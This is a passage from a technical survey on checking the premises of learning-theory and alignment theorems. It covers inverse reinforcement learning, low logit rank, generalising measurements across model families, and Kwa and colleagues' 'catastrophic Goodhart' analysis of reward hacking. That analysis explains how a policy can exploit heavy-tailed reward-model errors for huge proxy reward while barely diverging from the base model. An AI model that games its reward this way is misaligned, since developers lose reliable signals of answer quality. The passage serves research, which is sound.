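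The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model's prediction only in a tiny range around the observed actions. For example, someone who wants to drive slowly might have an odd attraction to one exact, high pedal position. The range is so narrow that her overall behaviour nearly matches the prediction, but an observer who sees only that one action would conclude that she likes speed. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

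For the encouraging result, they assume that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, the logarithm of each probability is a dome with a single peak, and a constant $c$ measures how sharply it curves. They then prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

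The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward. The right side averages the divergence between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde{\pi}$ over the situations she encounters. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

A smooth bound can still be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor, the number $\gamma$ by which a reward shrinks in value for each step of delay. With $|A|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$, the limit is

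$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde{\gamma})(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde{\gamma} - \gamma^*|$$

For five actions, rewards up to 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.90 and a true one of 0.89, the formula gives a bound of about 9.1. A model that picked among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6 from anyone's behaviour. The formula therefore guarantees almost nothing here, even though the discount factor is off by only 0.01.

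The experiments were more reassuring. Hong and colleagues simulated people who had false beliefs about their surroundings or cared too much about the near future, and small divergences went with small reward errors. They also collected games of Lunar Lander, in which players land a spacecraft, from 10 people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy. The reward error fell as the model improved. This tested only one path between two models, and the only unknown to infer was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

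They also found a simple navigation task that violates the log-concavity premise, and warn that anyone relying on the bound in such a case could get a catastrophically bad answer without knowing it. A premise report for this theorem would need to include a measured divergence and a value for $c$.

### When any error is too large

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined and for measuring error by the distance between rewards. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A very small reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

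Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that compares how two reward functions rank all policies. It is 0 when the rankings are the same, 1 when they are opposite, and about 0.5 when they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for any error in the assumed dynamics (the probabilities of what happens after each action). Both results cover the standard models of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality.

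A version of their three-state example shows why. A person can go straight to her destination or take a two-leg detour, and she always goes straight. Her true discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. Under that assumption, one reward function that fits her behaviour gives 1 for the direct route, 182 for the first leg of the detour and −200 for the second. The detour is then worth $182 - 0.91 \times 200 = 0$, which is less than the direct route. With her true factor of 0.90, the detour is worth 2, which is more. A machine that learned this reward and then planned with the correct factor would take the detour she always avoids.

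With an error of only 0.001, the same reversal happens if the rewards on the two legs are about ten times as large. Shrinking the error therefore never restores the guarantee, but limiting the size of the rewards could help. If no single reward can exceed 10 in size, an error of 0.01 changes the detour's value by at most 0.1, and a learned preference of 1 for the direct route holds for any error below 0.1. A breakdown value exists again, but only under a new premise about the size of rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, but point out that someone then has to ensure that the true reward is among them.

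They also prove that, for continuous models of behaviour, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can ruin the inference. They explain this with people who are almost indifferent. Someone who slightly prefers tea behaves much like someone who slightly prefers coffee, so a small error can reverse the inferred ranking. Serving either person the wrong drink would do little harm, but the paper's distance measure does not reflect this because it compares rankings and ignores how much is at stake.

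An error in the temperature, which sets how random people's choices are, doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive constant. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The rescaling would count as an error under Hong and colleagues' measure, but not under Skalse and Abate's.

### Work since 2025

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations in several environments, for use in others. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the expert gets worse. The guarantee limits the shortfall, which is how much worse a policy based on the learned reward does than the best possible policy. If the expert is imperfect, this limit has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations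 accumulate, and the other is proportional to the expert's own shortfall and remains however many demonstrations there are.

Villin and colleagues score policies partly on their randomness, so the temperature affects their conclusion. The expert's shortfall grows at most with the square of the relative error in the temperature, so the upper bound is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error. The result covers only experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, and the permitted gap between the two rewards is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the task's length. For a ten-step task, with the other constants set to 1, the gap can be at most 1/110. For larger gaps, the theorem gives no guarantee, though the method may still work.

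A bound can also weaken continuously but steeply. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a system that observes only part of its situation and forms beliefs about the rest. The bias in the learned reward shrinks with the square root of the error in those beliefs, so making the bias ten times smaller requires making the error a hundred times smaller.

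*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who infers people's preferences while they are still learning a task. If she assumes only that they eventually do about as well as the best fixed strategy, she can infer which action they prefer in each situation, but generally not how they rank the others. If she instead assumes that they follow the Boltzmann model, which is harder to satisfy, she can limit the error in her estimate of the whole reward function.

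The overall share of wrong answers may not be enough to describe wrong feedback, because it leaves out information that an engineer could use. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that the difficulty of learning from wrong feedback depends on how often the feedback is wrong, how strong the bias is, and how far apart the competing reward functions are. A system can overcome the problem if it can identify the cases with bad feedback and send its questions about them to a reliable source.

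Other researchers try to depend less on an exact model of people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour, and replaces the requirement for an exact model with one for a model that can represent everything the true model allows. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between behaviour and rewards from tasks where the rewards are already known. This method doesn't assume a particular theory of human choice, but the new tasks and people must resemble those in the training data.

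## Which systems the measurement covers

Researchers measure a premise in particular models and on particular inputs, but people tend to cite the theorem for a much wider class, such as "modern language models". Work on a premise called low logit rank is a good example, because the same three researchers measured the premise in several model families and proved theorems from it.

### Low logit rank in five models

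A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. These logits can be arranged in a table with one row for every possible opening of a text and one column for every pairing of a possible continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the model's logit for that token after that opening and continuation. The table's rank is the smallest number $d$ such that every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows. When $d$ is small, a short list of numbers about an opening is enough to work out the model's logits after any continuation. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that someone who can request a model's logits can efficiently build a close copy of the model if its table has low rank.

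A real model's table has low rank only approximately, and it is too large to write out in full. Golowich and colleagues therefore sampled about 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations for each of OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights. They computed the table's singular values, which measure how much each successive pattern contributes to it. The $i$-th value shrank roughly in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the table grows, but if it is below 1/2, high accuracy requires a rank that grows in proportion to the table.

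The exponent was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 1/2 for most of the other tables. For OLMo-1b before any training, it was 0.374.

These are narrow passes. Golowich and colleagues expect the same pattern in larger tables because the exponent hardly changed between samples of different sizes, but they mention that it tends to fall slightly as the samples grow. The theorem is about the complete table, so a small decline could matter. The fixed rank could also be enormous. With an exponent of 0.536, the relative error in a very large table shrinks like $r^{-0.036}$, where $r$ is the rank, so halving the error requires multiplying the rank by more than 200 million.

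The measurement covers nine of the 25 possible combinations of five models and five sources of text. All five models have results for encyclopedia text, but only OLMo-1b has them for scientific papers, code, mathematics and general web pages. Four of the five models have between 1 and 1.4 billion weights.

In a follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) replace exact low rank with an approximate version. They describe the result as the first end-to-end learning guarantee that plausibly captures modern language models. They tested the new premise on one model, OLMo2-1b. The error fell like $1/d^{0.1}$ as the rank $d$ grew, so halving it takes 1,024 times the rank, but the proof needs the error to fall like $1/d^{C}$ for some large constant $C$. They acknowledge this and cite the earlier measurements as further support.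 So far, though, the measurements don't show that the guarantee covers even OLMo2-1b.

### What to name

To judge the gap between the tested systems and the systems a theorem is quoted about, a reader needs several details:

- **The exact models, with version and size.**
- **The stage of training.** In OLMo-1b, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped early in training and then rose slowly. Developers also release many models both as a base version and as one trained to follow instructions.
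- **The inputs and how the researchers chose them.** In GPT-2, Tran and colleagues' update correlation changed sign when they shuffled the training data.
- **The settings and surrounding software,** including whether the model could reason before answering.
- **How the researchers got the number.** They may have read it from inside the model or estimated it from answers.
- **The date, and the class of systems the theorem is meant for.**

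*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows why the last two measurement details matter. It tested six premises of rational choice in twelve models by having each model choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked investments consistently, scoring at or near the maximum. But moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a plainly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two.

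For models with open weights, Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly. For closed models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated answers. All the models had to answer with a single token, which they compare to fast, intuitive thinking in people. The scores therefore don't show how the models choose after reasoning at length.

### Carrying a measurement to another system

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds in other environments, settings or populations. Transportability is a narrower, formal idea, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population where researchers can only observe. They use a selection diagram to show what the two populations share and where they differ. From the diagram, a researcher can work out before collecting any data whether the transfer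 is possible, and which findings she would need from each population. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, describe this as asking whether the commonalities override the differences.

The degree to which a premise holds isn't a causal effect, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose a theorem about the message filter assumes that its verdict never depends on a message's layout. The operator finds that this fails for 2% of short messages and 12% of long ones. In her support channel, 80% of messages are short, so the overall failure rate is 4%. In another channel only 30% are short, and she can calculate a rate of 9% there without testing the filter again:

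$$0.3 \times 2\% + 0.7 \times 12\% = 9\%$$

This works if the two channels differ only in their mix of lengths. If the second channel is in another language, the 2% and 12% may differ, so she has to measure them there.

So the two systems must share whatever makes the premise hold, and researchers often don't know what that is. There are some clues for low logit rank. The untrained OLMo-1b has the same architecture as the trained one but lacks the property, so architecture alone can't explain it. The patterns in the tables also overlapped significantly between every pair of trained models, including Mamba, whose architecture is unlike the others'. This suggests that the property comes from learning ordinary text, so other models trained on ordinary text probably have it too. It's less clear whether a model trained mostly on something else would have it.

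Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models have the same difficulty. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that they have no coherent theory of when a claim about one model should hold for another, and proposes several ways two models could correspond.

### Predicting a sixth family

In an invented example, researchers measure the convexity ratio in five model families and get 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.75. At the mean of 0.74, the convergence bound is about 1.35 times as large as in the convex case. An engineer wants to apply the theorem to a sixth family.

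The mean is a poor guide to a single new family, because the five differ so much from one another. Their standard deviation is 0.198. If the families are random draws from a Normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the sixth is

$$0.74 \pm 2.776 \times 0.198 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

or about 0.14 to 1.34. The 2.776 is the multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from only five values, and the 1/5 allows for error in the mean. At the bottom of this interval, the bound is about seven times as large as in the convex case. Testing more families would help only up to a point. With 20 families and the same mean and spread, the interval would still run from about 0.32 to 1.16.

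A rougher argument works without assuming a Normal distribution. If nothing distinguishes the sixth family from the other five in advance, it has a one in six chance of scoring lowest. Researchers would have to test 19 families to bring the chance that the next one scores lowest down to 5%.

Both calculations are optimistic because researchers don't choose families at random. They tend to pick ones with open weights that fit on their computers. If they had left out the fourth family because it was awkward to run, the other four would have given an interval of about 0.60 to 1.05, well above the fourth family's score of 0.40. If the families that are hard to test are also unusual in other ways, the interval will be too narrow, and researchers won't be able to tell from the data.

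Testing more models from the same families doesn't solve this. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models from five families, defining a family as the models released by one provider, which typically share features such as their pre-training method. For predicting how a new family will behave, the effective sample size is much closer to five than to 41, and may be smaller still if different providers train on much the same web pages. The study chose its models for diversity, which is a sensible way to look for exceptions but doesn't produce a random sample.

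### Trends with scale

Theorists often want to know about models larger than any they can test. If a premise holds better at each successive size, they may be tempted to extrapolate the trend to those models.

The researcher first has to make sure that model size is causing the trend. If the small models come from one family and the large ones from another, a difference in training data can look like an effect of scale. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studies how classical results on consensus fail in groups of language models. It guards against this problem by including four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, among its eight models.

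A trend can also depend on how researchers measure the premise. Theorems about agents that maximise a utility function assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Utility Engineering* (2025) collected 23 models' choices between pairs of outcomes and found that violations of transitivity fell sharply with scale, to below 1% in the largest.

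Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took some of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model passes for a given outcome and alternative if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. These are the pass rates for GPT-5.4:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
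|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model did best in both columns, and turning on reasoning made more difference than moving up one model size. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but say this needs more research.

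The low pass rates partly reflect strict scoring. Each test has six steps from one version to the next, so a model with an independent 5% chance of a reversal at each step would pass only about 74% of the time. This makes Mini's result easier to reconcile with *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), in which a single utility ranking correctly predicted 94.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's choices on pairs not used to fit it. Strict scoring doesn't explain why the largest model did worse than the middle one, contrary to the earlier trend.

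Extrapolation is safer when there is a reason for the trend. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, study the premise that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap. Their theory predicts that the average squared overlap is inversely proportional to the model's width (its number of dimensions). This roughly held in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models they measured, which have about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The theory also predicts that the size-dependent part of the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha_m}$, where $m$ is the width and $\alpha_m$ is about 1. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

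Even so, Liu and colleagues don't expect the trend in loss to continue unchanged. Developers made models wider as they scaled them up to 70 billion weights, but beyond that size they seem to have mainly added layers. Liu and colleagues expect a different source of error to become important in these larger models. The overlaps may still follow the same rule, but width would no longer limit the loss.

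Measurements of a premise at several model sizes can reasonably be extended to a somewhat larger model in the same family if the recipe stays the same and a curve fitted to the smaller sizes has already predicted the largest one tested. They no longer support that extension if the larger model uses a new training method, adds depth instead of width, or adds reasoning. The extension can also fail when a gradual change crosses a threshold. OLMo-7b's exponent for low logit rank is above 1/2, but if the exponent fell by only 0.02 for each tenfold increase in size, it would be below 1/2 for a model with 700 billion weights.

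### How quickly measurements age

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Some of these changes were within the margin of error, so the true pace may be a little slower. At seven weeks per leader, the lead will change three or four times between a paper's measurements and its publication if the paper takes six months to write and publish.

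OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later. The paper that Ajavi and colleagues published in June reported on GPT-5.4 and used GPT-5.5 to check the test questions. Researchers who rely on open-weight models can be much further behind the newest releases. Seven of the eight models in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, a paper from October 2026, were released in 2024.

An old measurement is still true of the model it was made on, so an operator who keeps using version two of her filter doesn't need a new measurement when someone releases a better model. But the old measurement may not hold for the filter's successor. The remedy is to measure again, which is easier if the original researchers publish their code and inputs. Buchanan and Foster publish their code and recommend it as a protocol for testing other agents.

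Ajavi and colleagues' main test takes about 420,000 queries per model, which limits how often anyone can repeat it. Measuring low logit rank requires logits, which the provider of a closed model may not release, so in some cases only the developer can repeat the measurement. It makes sense to check premises close to their breakdown value first. An exponent of 0.536 with a threshold of 0.5 needs checking in every new model, while a premise with a wide margin can wait until the architecture or training method changes.

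Researchers could also publish a prediction interval before each new measurement. If the measured values repeatedly fell outside these intervals, engineers would learn that results from one generation of models don't reliably predict results for the next.

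## Alignment theorems published with a test of their premises

Like the researchers who measured low logit rank, a few alignment theorists have tested premises of their own theorems. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, they proved that a standard safeguard can fail if the reward model's errors are sometimes extreme, and then looked for extreme scores in two real reward models.

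### Proxy reward, true utility and error

The true utility $V$ of a chatbot's answer is how good the answer really is, and its proxy reward $U$ is the score a reward model gives it. The error is $X = U - V$, so an answer worth 4 that scores 7 has an error of 3. Training pushes $U$ up, which can raise $V$, $X$ or both.

The safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the base model, the chatbot as it was before this training. Developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

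$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model's policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's divergence low, so that the policy produces the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Whether this works depends on how heavy the tail of the error's distribution is. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a quantity exceeds $x$. A distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(x)$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning $e^{sx}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit for every positive $s$. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

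### Heavy-tailed error

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a divergence below $\epsilon$.

The proof constructs such a policy, which behaves almost exactly like the base model but with probability $c/t$ gives an answer that scores above $t$. Those answers add at least about $c$ to the average reward, and the divergence is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. The table gives the divergence for $c = 10$.

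| Tail of the proxy reward | $t = 100$ | $t = 1{,}000$ | $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $1/t^3$ | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, $e^{-t}$ | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 500 | about 5,000 | about 5 million |

The exponential distribution is the boundary case. With a heavier tail, the policy can raise its reward with almost no penalty by making its rare answers more extreme.

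These policies may be no more useful than the base model. If utility is light-tailed, a small divergence can change its average only slightly. For a Normal utility with standard deviation $\sigma$, a divergence of $d$ raises the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$. The table's divergence of 0.0003 can therefore raise it by at most about 2% of a standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of very high reward and no gain in utility "catastrophic Goodhart".

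The argument also applies to language models because a chatbot's reward depends only on the finished text. For any reweighting of the finished texts' probabilities, some policy produces the texts with the new probabilities.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist but does not show that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow large. To see whether the failure could happen, they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The model ended up writing long runs of "the", with proxy rewards above a billion. They point out that capping the rewards would have prevented this, because capped rewards are light-tailed by definition. But a cap can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason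 to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### Light-tailed, independent error

The second main result is more encouraging. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the average utility of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The formal statement of this theorem leaves out independence, although the paper's introduction and discussion both include it. The last step of the published proof also seems to take the result for granted, but there is a direct argument. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

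$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$$

If $X$ and $V$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so training selects for utility exactly as if there were no error. If $V$ is Normal, its average rises by $\sigma_V^2/\beta$. This argument holds only if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as Normal tails do. An exponential error counts as light-tailed under the paper's definition, but with such an error, no best policy exists once $\beta$ is small enough.

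Kwa and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for a system that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold. An earlier online essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains the intuition. Under a Normal distribution, a value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it, so a high total most likely comes from utility and error both being fairly high. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from one of them being enormous. If error has a much heavier tail than utility, raising the threshold just selects answers with larger errors.

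### The test on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested a small OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. They chose models that did reasonably well on a benchmark for reward models.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. (One sentence in the paper names Llama 7B-chat as the second of these models, but the figures and results are for Starling.) They also used Llama 7B-chat to generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored them with Starling. The second sample is closer to the premise, because the theorem is about rewards under the base model, and a chatbot's base model would not be a random token generator.

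They examined the scores with probability plots, which compare a sample with a chosen distribution, and with the Hill estimator. The Hill estimator divides each of the $k$ highest scores by the $(k+1)$th highest and averages the logarithms of the ratios. For a power law $1/x^a$, the estimate should settle near $1/a$ as $k$ varies.

| Reward model and text | Result |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, random tokens | Approximately Normal |
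| Starling 7B, random tokens | Heavier than Normal; the exponential plot fits either a light or a heavy tail and has an outlier; the Hill estimate is about 0.20 for higher values and fluctuates for lower ones |
| Starling 7B, text from Llama 7B-chat | Approximately Normal with a left skew; the exponential plot bends towards a lighter tail; the Hill estimate never settles |

The second row is ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues consider its Hill estimate consistent with a light tail, but it would also fit a power law of $1/x^5$. A Normal distribution with mean zero, which has a light tail, gives an estimate of about 0.16 if the calculation starts two standard deviations out, and 0.09 if it starts at three. So a single value near 0.20 doesn't show whether the tail is light or heavy. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the estimate but doesn't affect the theorem.

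A Hill estimate that doesn't settle is weak evidence for a light tail. The lognormal distribution, which Kwa and colleagues use for the error in a simulation, is heavy-tailed, but its Hill estimate drifts towards zero. The exponential plot is better evidence because it compares the scores with the exponential distribution, which is the boundary between light and heavy tails. On text from Llama, the plot favours a light tail.

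*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a parametric model to the tail or check whether its parameters were stable. The sample would have limited the precision of such a fit. In the usual model, a shape parameter $\xi$ above zero means a power-law tail, and estimating it from $k$ extreme scores gives a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. If the true shape is 0 and the fit uses the top 1% of 16,000 scores, the 95% interval extends about 0.15 either way, which is too wide to rule out a power law of $1/x^{10}$, with a shape of 0.1.

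Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling would score highly. Llama was extremely unlikely to write the highest-scoring sequence the search found. A policy that used that sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from Llama but gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. If rewards were Normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could gain about five standard deviations. The search therefore didn't find the enormous rewards at low divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

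### What Kwa and colleagues didn't measure

The test covered the proxy reward, but the theorems about utility depend on the error, which is the difference between the proxy reward and the true utility. To measure the error, researchers would need to know the true utility of each answer. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed reward as a strong sign of a light-tailed error. They note that the reward could be light-tailed even if utility and error were both heavy-tailed, but large errors would then have to cancel large utilities, which they don't expect in practice.

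The search was also incomplete. There are more than $10^{2000}$ possible token sequences, and the researchers say they can't rule out a tail heavy enough to cause trouble in some situations. In one sense the premise always holds, because a model with a limited input length has a finite number of inputs and therefore a highest score. The researchers count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. That makes the premise a matter of degree, but they don't give a scale for it.

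Independence is the least plausible premise, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. Their main evidence is that the theorem's conclusion failed in experiments by Gao and others, who found in 2023 that heavy optimisation against small reward models eventually reduces true utility. Light-tailed, independent errors can't produce this result, so at least one premise must have been false in those experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it was independence, but they also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that Gao's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the ones they tested didn't.

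The earlier essay gives another reason to doubt independence. More complicated plans are likely to have more variable effects and to be harder to evaluate. A reviewer of the essay went further and called independence implausible, because people usually worry about a proxy that works in ordinary cases but fails elsewhere. For example, a human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but be completely misled by one designed to manipulate her.

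If utility and error are jointly Normal, it is easy to work out how much dependence matters. The best policy changes average utility by

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \rho\,\sigma_V \sigma_X}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between utility and error. If the error has twice the standard deviation of utility, the breakdown value is a correlation of −0.5, below which training makes the answers worse. If the error varies less than utility, no correlation can do this.

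When utility and error are not jointly Normal, they can be uncorrelated and still too dependent for stronger selection to keep raising utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is Normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores an answer correctly unless its utility is between −1 and 1, in which case it adds a Normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. To score at least 6, a correctly scored answer needs a utility of at least 6, which happens about once in a billion answers. Answers that reach 6 through a large error are more than a million times as common. As the score required for selection rises, the average utility of the selected answers approaches a fixed limit instead of growing indefinitely. The paper gives that limit as 0, but it is 1, because among the answers with errors, those with higher utility need smaller errors to pass. If the error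 affected only answers with a utility between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is lower than the average of 0 without selection.

So researchers would have to check that the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, and also measure how their spread varies with utility.

### Measurements on newer reward models

Later studies mostly agree that rewards for ordinary text have light tails. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly Normal overall but less so on individual prompts, partly because of very low scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave a small model's work on competition mathematics. In nine further check examples, the scores as a whole were far from Normal, but a Normal curve fitted the top 20% well. The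 top 20% of a Normal distribution starts less than one standard deviation above the mean, but the Goodhart theorems are about much rarer scores.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) comes closer to measuring error, because each problem has an answer that a computer can check. It covers six newer reward models and 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. The researchers compared the scores of correct and incorrect responses and studied best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grew, accuracy often improved slowly, levelled off or fell. Predictions based on the tails of the two score distributions matched these patterns, including the $n$ at which accuracy peaked. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a similar tail measurement as an audit before deployment.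 The audit also requires an independent check of which answers are right.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, provide the scale that the 2024 paper lacked. They assume that the probability of a reward larger than $x$ in size is at most

$$2\exp\!\big(-(x/K)^{\theta}\big)$$

for some constant $K$. A Normal tail has $\theta = 2$, an exponential tail has $\theta = 1$, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The highest of $n$ rewards then grows at most in proportion to $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. For 10,000 answers, this factor is about 3 if $\theta$ is 2, 9 if it is 1 and 85 if it is 0.5.

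The paper reports that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Under the usual KL penalty, the score from a second, stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. The score was much more stable with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large changes in an answer's probability more heavily.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in the same Skywork model whose top scores had looked Normal on mathematics. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the policy's rewards became heavier than a Normal tail. A developer therefore can't use a measurement on ordinary answers to predict the rewards that training will produce. The heavier tail doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the texts were different, or show that the theorem's premise fails, because the premise is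 about text from the base model.

The distribution of scores matters even when the scores are capped. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses scores between 0 and 1, which are light-tailed by definition, but it still estimates how quickly each prompt's scores thin out near 1 and adjusts its selection method accordingly.

### Expansion in film reviews

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) tested a premise that relates more directly to the size of the conclusion. Like the convexity theorem for a weak teacher and a strong student, its result explains how a student model can correct mistakes in its teacher's labels.

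The premise is called expansion. Call an example good if the teacher labelled it correctly and bad if not, and let each example's neighbours be its paraphrases. Expansion with constant $c$ requires that, for each large enough set of good examples of a certain kind, the share of bad examples with a neighbour in the set is more than $c$ times the set's share of the good examples. A student that treats paraphrases alike then can't copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting many good examples wrong. If the student gives every example the same label as all its neighbours, the theorem reduces to

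$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate.

Lang and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible" and negative if it contained "horrible" more often. It gave no label when the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. Lang and colleagues generated the paraphrases with language models.

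| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Upper bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's worst actual error in five runs | 4% | 35% |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem. They correctly separate the negative reviews, where the student beat its teacher, from the positive ones, where it didn't. The simpler inequality also separates them. It guarantees an improvement on the teacher only if $c$ exceeds the disagreement divided by $1.5\alpha$, which is about 0.73 for negative reviews and 0.59 for positive ones. The measured expansion $c$ is above this threshold for negative reviews and below it for positive ones.

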